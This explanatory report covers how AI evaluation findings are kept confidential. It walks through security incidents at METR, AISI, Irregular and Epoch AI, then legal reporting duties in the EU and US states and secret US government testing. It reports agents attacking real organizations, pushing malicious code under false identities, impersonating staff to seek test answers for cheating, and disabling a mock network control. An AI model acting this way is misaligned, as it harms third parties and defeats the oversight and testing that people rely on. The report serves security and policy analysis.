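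The first incident began in March 2026 on a server that a researcher had set up personally. The researcher, who had no access to either sensitive category, was using it to run AI agents and intended it to require a Google login. They had an AI write most of the software, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off, so anyone on the internet could open the server for several days. An attacker found the server, obtained a key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

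METR was slow to notice because its large evaluations normally used a lot of computing and often produced spurious error messages, which staff had grown used to. Its internal dashboard also did not show everyone when the developer was refusing requests for exceeding a limit. Because the developer had given METR the credits for free, there was no bill to alert staff and, at the time, no way to set a spending limit on the key.

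Once METR realized that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, it traced the problem to the server, cancelled the researcher's access and replaced the exposed credentials. It told the AI company concerned and had its security consultant, Calif, check the findings. METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on outside devices, required a security review before researchers make applications public, and added spending alerts where it could.

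The attacker obtained no evaluation findings, mainly because the researcher had no sensitive ones. The login protection failed, but the division of METR's data still limited the damage. The incident also gives some support to having evaluators work on the developer's own devices, as in later embedded evaluations.

### METR's public transcript viewer

The second incident came closer to a leak of findings. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR watched them scan its newly launched services, try stolen passwords and attempt to trick staff into revealing their credentials. The hackers used AI agents to automate much of the search for weaknesses.

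Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. The queries were supposed to return only published data, but a bug would have let someone retrieve unpublished results. The database was meant to hold only material from public models, but METR had earlier put some sensitive model outputs in it by mistake, which made the exposure more serious.

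An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a reward. The attackers had tested the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the right files and download them without producing an error message.

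This conclusion is reasonable, but METR reached it through its own investigation with a consultant it hired, and it depends on how complete the records were. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier logs had gaps. According to a footnote, METR took the vulnerable service down when it first learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, though the attackers did not try it again.

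METR initially turned off nearly all its public services and blocked its own staff from sensitive data while it investigated. It now runs public applications separately from its internal systems, so a wrong setting on a public page should not expose confidential results. It also hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner and commissioned Calif to run more test attacks on its defences. These measures address the weakness more directly than METR's existing SOC 2 Type I certification. For that certification, an auditor assesses the design of an organization's controls at one point in time, and a sound design can't guarantee that nobody will put a private transcript in a public database.

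METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor wording changes in response. Developers have an interest in such an account because a compromise of an evaluator's database could expose several compartments at once. The disclosure evidently did not lead Anthropic to exclude METR that October.

### Outgoing traffic at the AI Security Institute

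Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure in July 2026, while testing seven models as agents on a cybersecurity challenge in simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

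On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual data transfers from one of the test systems. The evaluation team began checking the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and declared an incident. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within about an hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

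The response took only an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI noticed it through general security monitoring because it had not built real-time monitoring for this evaluation. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

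AISI does not report that any evaluation findings leaked, and no agent tried to break into its internal systems. However, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and a stranger who read them might have learned something about a confidential test. Such a leak would have been minor compared with the attempted attack, but it could have happened without any employee mishandling a document.

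After the incident, AISI began work on tighter network controls and monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. Internet access will require a specific justification. AISI also planned an outside review by METR. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting incidents only afterwards would not be enough, as Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

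Like AISI, Irregular found that traffic had left an evaluation. The company, which runs cyber tests for OpenAI, had meant to keep some of them offline, but a wrong setting gave the models internet access, according to Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. The name of a fictional target matched a real website, which a model then attacked. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks for such matches but missed this one. Irregular paused the evaluations.

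Anthropic found three more incidents by reviewing its past transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models that reached the internet from, or while working with, an outside evaluator's test environment, then gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Transcripts can therefore reveal a breach that everyone missed at the time, which is a good reason to keep them even though they are sensitive.

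### The attempts on Epoch AI's evaluation logs

In October 2026, AI agents went looking for confidential evaluation material during a test run by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company. The company wanted to see how agents behaved when given an impossible task, so it told them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and never to give up. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems used to test AI models and maintained by Epoch AI, a research organization.

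On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private evaluation logs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Over three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some of them in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up. They tried more than 200 times to reach the FrontierMath logs. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened by reading the agents' transcripts and alerted Epoch the next morning.

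The two organizations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents reached the real website despite Trajectory Labs' restrictions. From 26 October, Epoch knowingly took part in further experiments with internet access, and its live systems received more than 65,000 requests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in all and states that the agents accessed no private data.

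Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this independently. What the agents were seeking matters more for Epoch's security than which model it was, because the logs could have revealed how models performed, and possibly private test material. OpenAI found that its models in the Hugging Face breach were also seeking secret information they could use to cheat on their test. An evaluator's files can therefore attract the systems being evaluated, as well as thieves and competitors.

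Trajectory Labs admitted that it should have obtained Epoch's permission and added more safeguards before the first test. It now recommends strictly isolated environments even for evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reported that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

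### Controlling what leaves a test environment

The incidents at AISI, Irregular and Trajectory Labs show why a test environment needs outgoing-traffic control, which limits the outside systems that its computers can contact, in addition to the defenses against intruders that many organizations concentrate on. A simple version blocks every destination except a short list that the test requires, and records attempts to reach any other. Staff can copy common tools into the environment beforehand, so the agent has less need for the open internet.

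Suppose Calder tests Heron on a computer that also holds last month's transcripts. If Heron's agent can contact any website, one mistake could send the transcripts out with its ordinary traffic. Calder should keep old transcripts elsewhere and enforce the network limits on equipment that the agent can't change. TecnoAndroid reports that in one of Trajectory Labs' later experiments, agents switched off a mock network control in all three completed runs. The environment had no internet connection, so this didn't give them a way out.

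Calder also needs someone to act on the records. METR's stolen key generated a lot of traffic, but staff were used to large volumes. An evaluation report is much smaller than the data that large tests routinely move, so an alarm based only on volume might miss its transfer. An alarm triggered by unfamiliar destinations would work better, particularly if the system could stop the transfer until a person had checked it.

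Strict limits can make a cyber test less realistic. A human attacker can search the web and download new tools, so a model without those options may look less dangerous than it is. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic with more precise controls, which it was already using in its other evaluations. A tester could also start offline and open a specific connection only when the results would be hard to interpret without it.

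Controls on outgoing traffic would have done little to prevent the exposure of the Mythos draft, because Anthropic's publishing system was supposed to send files to visitors. They also would not have stopped someone from using a supplier's valid login. These cases called for private default settings and closer control of accounts. Even a well-contained test produces results that someone must eventually send to the developer or the government, and that transfer needs its own protection.

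## Reports filed by law with the EU AI Office and US states

Developers choose their evaluators, but the law also requires them to report some test results to government agencies. In the European Union, developers report on their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. In California, they send much shorter summaries to the state's emergency-management agency. A thief would learn far more from the European report, which can include samples of a model's most dangerous answers.

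### What a Model Report must contain

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission, the act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though this threshold is under review. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

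Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the EU market. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, has signed and wants to sell Heron in Europe. In its report, Calder must justify why Heron's risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to release the model. It must include every test result relevant to the risk and describe how it ran the test, scored it and drew out the model's abilities. The Code also requires Calder to compare the risks with safeguards in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Calder would therefore have to give the AI Office both Heron's 57 per cent and its 31 per cent.

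The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. For Heron's virology test, that means at least five of the 200 secret questions, with the model's answers. Random selection stops Calder from submitting only innocuous transcripts, but it also means Calder can't withhold the most hazardous one if it is drawn.

Several other parts would interest an attacker or a rival. Calder has to describe each safeguard and its limitations, which would presumably include the rewording that gets past Heron's filter. It also has to describe all its security measures, outline the techniques it plans to use over the next six months, and report developments that change risk more broadly, such as an architecture that makes models much more efficient. Some of this resembles what Anthropic redacted from METR's study of its progress.

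The Model Report includes an outside evaluator's report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict agreement between Calder and an evaluator could keep the evaluator's findings out. However, the Code lets evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which would be useful if they and the developer disagreed about it.

### Delivery, redactions and the public summary

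Calder must give the AI Office access to the report by the time Heron goes on the market. If the office believes Calder is acting in good faith, Calder can take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report covers the reasons for release and any changes to the wider picture of risk, so it may already contain some of the most commercially sensitive passages. Calder must get later updates to the office within five business days of approving them internally. While Heron remains among Calder's most capable models, Calder must normally send an update at least every six months.

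Calder may redact the AI Office's copy of a Model Report only where national security laws require it. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, but it can't redact a Model Report for that reason. The AI Office may therefore read passages that an evaluator working inside the company never sees.

The public gets much less. The *Code of Practice* requires Calder to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and Calder may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If Heron qualified as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model Calder had already assessed, Calder would not have to publish a summary.

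A signatory can deliver its report through a public link or through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. The European Commission requires providers to send documents related to their obligations through a platform called EU SEND, which it says protects the documents' confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. That rule seems to cover Model Reports. But the Commission also publishes an ordinary email address for developers that need to notify it of a model with systemic risk. An employee who attached the full report to an email to that address would create copies in several mailboxes that EU SEND does not protect.

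### Article 78 and requests from the public

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, governs how the report is handled once it arrives. It binds the Commission, national market-surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the act. They must protect trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. A contractor hired by the AI Office to repeat Calder's tests would have the same duty as an official.

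Authorities may request only the data that is strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. This limits follow-up questions more than it limits the Model Report, which signatories have promised to send without waiting for a request. Authorities must also have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, which the article does not define, and must delete data once they no longer need it. Developers, by contrast, have a duty under the Code to keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Calder may therefore have to guard Heron's transcripts long after the AI Office has deleted its copy.

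Article 78 lets authorities share information with each other. They must consult the authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it, but this rule appears to concern AI used by police, border and asylum authorities, so it would seldom protect a Model Report. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the United States should seek such an agreement, because the AI Office will soon hold information useful to American public safety. Each agreement would add readers whom Calder had no part in choosing.

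A 2001 EU regulation also lets citizens and residents request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document qualifies for protection, the Commission must release the rest.

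A journalist who asked for Heron's report would probably not get the virology transcripts, but might get some of Calder's reasons for releasing the model. This disclosure would be lawful even if Calder objected. However, the official preparing the document could release a hazardous sentence without recognizing it, since that might take a biologist. The Commission normally consults the company before releasing its document, unless it is already clear whether the document can be released, so Calder would normally have a chance to point the sentence out.

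### The scientific panel's access

The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of independent experts, which has 60 members and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) makes it hard for any of them to see a developer's documents. This matters because 60 extra readers would be a serious risk to the security of a Model Report.

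The panel member leading a task, called the rapporteur, first needs permission from at least a third of the panel's members, currently 20. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers only what the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess the request. If it agrees, the Commission can order the developer to supply the documents.

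Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read the material they receive, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security problem. It must provide "secure means" of access, but the regulation does not specify whether this is a guarded reading room or a file to download. This matters because an expert can copy a downloaded file without anyone noticing.

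The regulation also creates a secure interface, which the panel uses to send the AI Office "qualified alerts" about models that may pose serious risks. Developers do not file reports through it. At least a simple majority of the panel must approve each alert. If an alert were based on a developer's documents, most of the members voting could not have read them and would have to rely on the few colleagues who had. Limiting access protects the documents but makes it harder for the panel to catch a mistake in the alert.

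Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The Commission also publishes members' names, CVs and interests. Outsiders need this information to check for conflicts of interest, but an attacker can also use it to identify targets.

### Incident reports and the Commission's questions

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days of a death, and within 15 days of other serious harm. The Commission has published a form for these reports (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

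The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. Later reports must analyse the cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any failure of the safeguards. If someone used the rewording to get past Heron's filter and caused serious harm, Calder's report could contain a working attack on the filter. Calder could redact the attack only if other EU law required it to.

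The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the office may not yet have full reports on those models.

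The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn that the company may be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

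Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that by early November the largest companies had answered the questions about safety and the office was analysing their replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from tests, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

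She was complaining that information had not reached the AI Office, not that it had leaked from there. Outsiders would have trouble recognizing a leaked filing, because they do not know what the confidential version contains and the same passage might have come from the developer or an evaluator. The office's files are nevertheless becoming more attractive to steal, because a single set of answers from the largest developers about how they protect their models would help an attacker choose the least protected one.

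The Commission has said little publicly about its own security. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that a journalist had asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing in case EU bodies gained access to frontier models. A spokesman replied only that it would take the necessary precautions. He was discussing access to models, not filings, and an institution can have good security without describing it to reporters, but developers can't judge from his answer how well their reports are protected.

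### California's shorter filings

California's SB 53 puts its strictest duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster response coordinator, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Kodama and Chen explain that the summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

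These filings can reveal models that the public doesn't know exist. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview available internally for about six weeks before announcing it. A leaked summary from those weeks could have revealed the model to competitors.

A developer that fails to send a required document faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the act lets the developer decide much of what an assessment covers. Like Kolt and colleagues, Arnold and Llerena worry that this kind of duty discourages rigorous testing.

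SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential way to submit these summaries and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It also exempts the summaries and incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. The EU would instead decide passage by passage which parts of a requested Model Report to release. California's exemption avoids the risk that an official will release a hazardous sentence by mistake, but it also means journalists can't use public records requests to obtain the harmless parts.

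Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. In an emergency, the report may go to the police or another suitable authority. These reports can be shared more widely than the summaries of internal use. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From 2027, the office must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information about incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, anyone who follows the news may still be able to tell which developer an incident involved.

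California's incident reports contain less worth stealing than European ones. Arnold and Llerena say they require little more than the date and a brief summary. The duty to report also covers fewer events. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to evade the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face met all these conditions, so California might have had no right to a report on it.

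| Filing | Recipient | Onward sharing | Public version | Penalty for improper disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | AI Office | Foreign regulators if an agreement protects confidentiality; panel experts have a separate, restricted procedure for documents | Summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk | Disciplinary action for officials; possible dismissal for panel experts |
| EU serious-incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | As for a Model Report | The Code requires none | As for a Model Report |
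| California summary of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | Staff with a specific need to know | None; exempt from public-records requests | The act's fines apply to developers, not officials |
| California incident report | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Legislature, governor, federal government and other state agencies | Anonymized annual report from 2027; the filing itself is exempt | The act's fines apply to developers, not officials |

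### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's, and it also requires regular reports on the risks of internal use. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, to oversee developers. Two agencies with different staff and computer systems will therefore hold similar material from any developer that operates in both states.

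Kodama and Chen point out two main differences between New York's rules and California's. New York requires more detail in the safety framework that each developer publishes, and it allows only 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Earlier reports can help officials limit the damage, but employees have less time to check what they send. They may include a technical detail that later turns out to be both wrong and sensitive.

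Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which defines critical safety incidents the same way as the other two states and will require audits from 2028. An auditor can't do much with a three-page summary, and will probably need to see test results, internal records and perhaps transcripts. The audits should therefore produce better evidence than an unchecked filing, but they will give another organization access to the underlying material. It would make sense for the auditor to read the most hazardous parts on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

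A state that has the information may be unable to share it with someone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing assessments of internal use. If a filing revealed a surprising advance in a model's ability to do AI research, they argue, it would be of little value "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They want governors, legislatures and the federal government to receive such information, provided that it stays confidential. That condition would be hard to meet, because a federal agency with the specialists to interpret a filing would also have more people, more systems and more political interest in the contents.

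### One report for all regulators

In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A report would cover two dangers: a model acting harmfully on its own, and an employee or contractor misusing or stealing it. For each, the developer would examine whether the model or person has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

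The material on employees would go in a separate confidential annex. It would describe who has access to which models, how the company vets and monitors them, and how it tries to stop theft. Delaney and colleagues note that a malicious insider could use these details to find weaknesses in the company's security. They also advise developers to consider, when redacting the public version, that misbehaving AI systems might read it. This seems more plausible given that agents have gone looking for Epoch AI's evaluation logs.

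A common report has security advantages. Calder's staff would write and check one document instead of three, so fewer drafts would circulate. They would also decide once how to describe the filter's weakness, so readers would have fewer differing summaries to piece together.

But if Calder sent the same full document to every regulator, a thief could get everything by breaking into the least secure office. The common report would be a shared point of failure, a system or person whose compromise exposes several compartments at once. California requires only a summary, so sending it the full version would add risk without meeting any legal requirement. The guide acknowledges that its recommendations go beyond the legal minimum. It recommends that developers include a technical annex with the prompts, tools and scoring rules for every evaluation, which would help an auditor repeat the tests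 but also help a thief who had obtained the model.

The guide also calls for developers to send a new safety argument within 14 days of a significant increase in risk, and otherwise to report every three months. After two years, each regulator could hold eight or more versions. A reader who compared them could see when Calder gave a new model to its staff or doubled the number of people allowed to use one.

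The best arrangement is probably for Calder to send every regulator the same core report and vary the attachments. The core report could contain the conclusion, main scores and account of uncertainty, while only the AI Office would also receive the random samples and the description of Heron's architecture. Calder could keep the annex on employees as a separate document and send it only to regulators that need it, preferably through a different channel. This would take more administration than a single file, but a break-in at one state office would not expose Heron's virology answers.

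### Voluntary sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers also tell each other about dangers, even though they are commercial rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this sharing from reporting to a government in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). An incident report normally goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that the rules define. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust, because a participant who expects a fine or a lawsuit will say less.

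Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part in the Forum's pilot. Their agreement lets recipients use shared information only for specified safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or planning for incidents. A rival that learned how Calder's filter failed could use the information to repair its own filter, but not to improve a product in some unrelated way.

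That limit is hard to enforce because engineers may remember what they read when they design their next model. The agreement's narrow scope helps, since a company can describe a weakness without sharing its full evaluation report. The Frontier Model Forum claims the first year led to concrete security improvements at its member firms, but its brief gives no examples, so outsiders can't compare the benefit with the risk.

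The Forum is also exploring ways to share information with governments, and warns against rules under which taking part would trigger a duty to report. Suppose Calder joins and wants to tell the other members about the rewording that defeats its filter. They could test their own filters the same day. If telling them also obliged Calder to file an incident report, its lawyers might advise it to wait until it had fixed its filter, and the other companies' filters could remain vulnerable to the same rewording in the meantime.

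## Secret government testing in the United States and sharing with Britain

EU and California regulators mostly read what developers send them. The US federal government also tests frontier models itself, so it has its own findings to protect. In 2026 it reportedly stopped publishing some of these findings and refused to release the rules of its testing program. For a time it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

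### Who tests models for the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI staff examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. If CAISI tested Heron, a model from the fictional developer Calder, it would probably want the version that never refuses.

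CAISI has published some of its results, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). DIGITIMES, which published Hsiao's article, had reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to unreleased models.

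Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He welcomed the involvement of the intelligence agencies but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without receiving any company's secrets. If the halt covers such reports, a promise of confidentiality to developers can't be the reason for it, though a hazardous finding could be.

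A week before the Journal's report, President Trump signed an executive order that gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps defend the government's most sensitive computer systems. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

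Heron's virology score would not bring it under the framework, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. But suppose Heron is also very good at finding software flaws. Calder could ask the government whether Heron is a covered model. If it is, Calder could give officials access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. Calder and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to receive Heron early and strengthen critical infrastructure before the public release.

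The order requires protections for the models officials receive, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It also states that this part may not be read to authorize compulsory licensing. Participation is therefore formally voluntary, but developers had reason to doubt how freely they could decline.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes the government's reason as an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak finding. The department lifted the controls completely after eighteen days of private negotiations with Anthropic.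 Few of the millions of people who could see the shutdown could judge whether the finding justified the government's response.

### Classified information and company secrets

Classified information is information that an authorized government official has formally designated as likely to damage national security if disclosed. To read it, a person needs a security clearance as well as a need to know, and disclosing it without permission can be a crime. A company's confidential information has no such official status. The company decides what to protect, relies on contracts and trade-secret law to protect it, and can usually publish it whenever it likes. (Confusingly, "Confidential" is also the name of the lowest level of classification in the United States.)

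Classification protects a test result well, but it can keep the result from the people best able to notice that it is wrong. Calder could publish its own test results, but if the NSA ran Heron through the classified benchmark, Calder could not publish that score and might be unable to discuss it with most of its staff. The executive order allows agencies to share such assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company like Anthropic, which promises to share its full risk report with at least 200 employees, would have to leave a classified score out of the report unless at least 200 employees had clearances.

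### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the non-profit's later lawsuit for the document, cites an Axios report in which the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that on 4 August officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them the framework would stay private.

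It is unclear how much even the largest developers knew beforehand. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, tportal's Croatian summary of Axios' reporting, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said that those companies had not yet seen the framework's details on the day of the briefing. Both accounts could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

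Officials cited national security as a reason for the secrecy and said the document was still changing. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the program works. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Neither could do much harm by knowing which agency receives a model and how long the agency may keep it.

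The framework probably also sets out how officials must protect what developers give them, since tportal reports that it should define standards for confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. If so, a developer that wasn't briefed can't find out how the government would guard its model before deciding whether to hand it over. Semafor found that companies were already worried about this, and that firms not briefed might stay out because they knew too little.

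### The freedom-of-information suit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records. It requested the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued the four agencies, which are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

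Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark, the thresholds or any model's results. Even if it won everything it asked for, the public would learn how the government reviews models but not what those reviews found.

By mid-September the Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) learned almost nothing from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussions.

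Protect Democracy then narrowed its request under an agreement with the administration. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce the key documents, in a letter from the National Cyber Director's office. The letter, dated 30 October, came with a list describing each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, summarizes the letter and the list. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

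| Withheld records | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared, June to September 2026 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, and Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 covers several kinds of internal communication, including advice to the president, discussion before a decision and legal advice.

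It is surprising that the government claimed Exemption 1 for the framework, because that exemption protects only properly classified information and the White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it afterwards, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The government says in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but outsiders can't tell which of the seven pages would cause that damage. The government also says it can't separate out any part for release.

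The 28 messages contain both government and company secrets. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. An attacker might well want to know which organizations hold a powerful unreleased model, since the least protected of them would be the easiest to steal it from. But the names would also show whether officials had favored some companies over others. The government could reduce the risk by publishing the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, without naming the partners.

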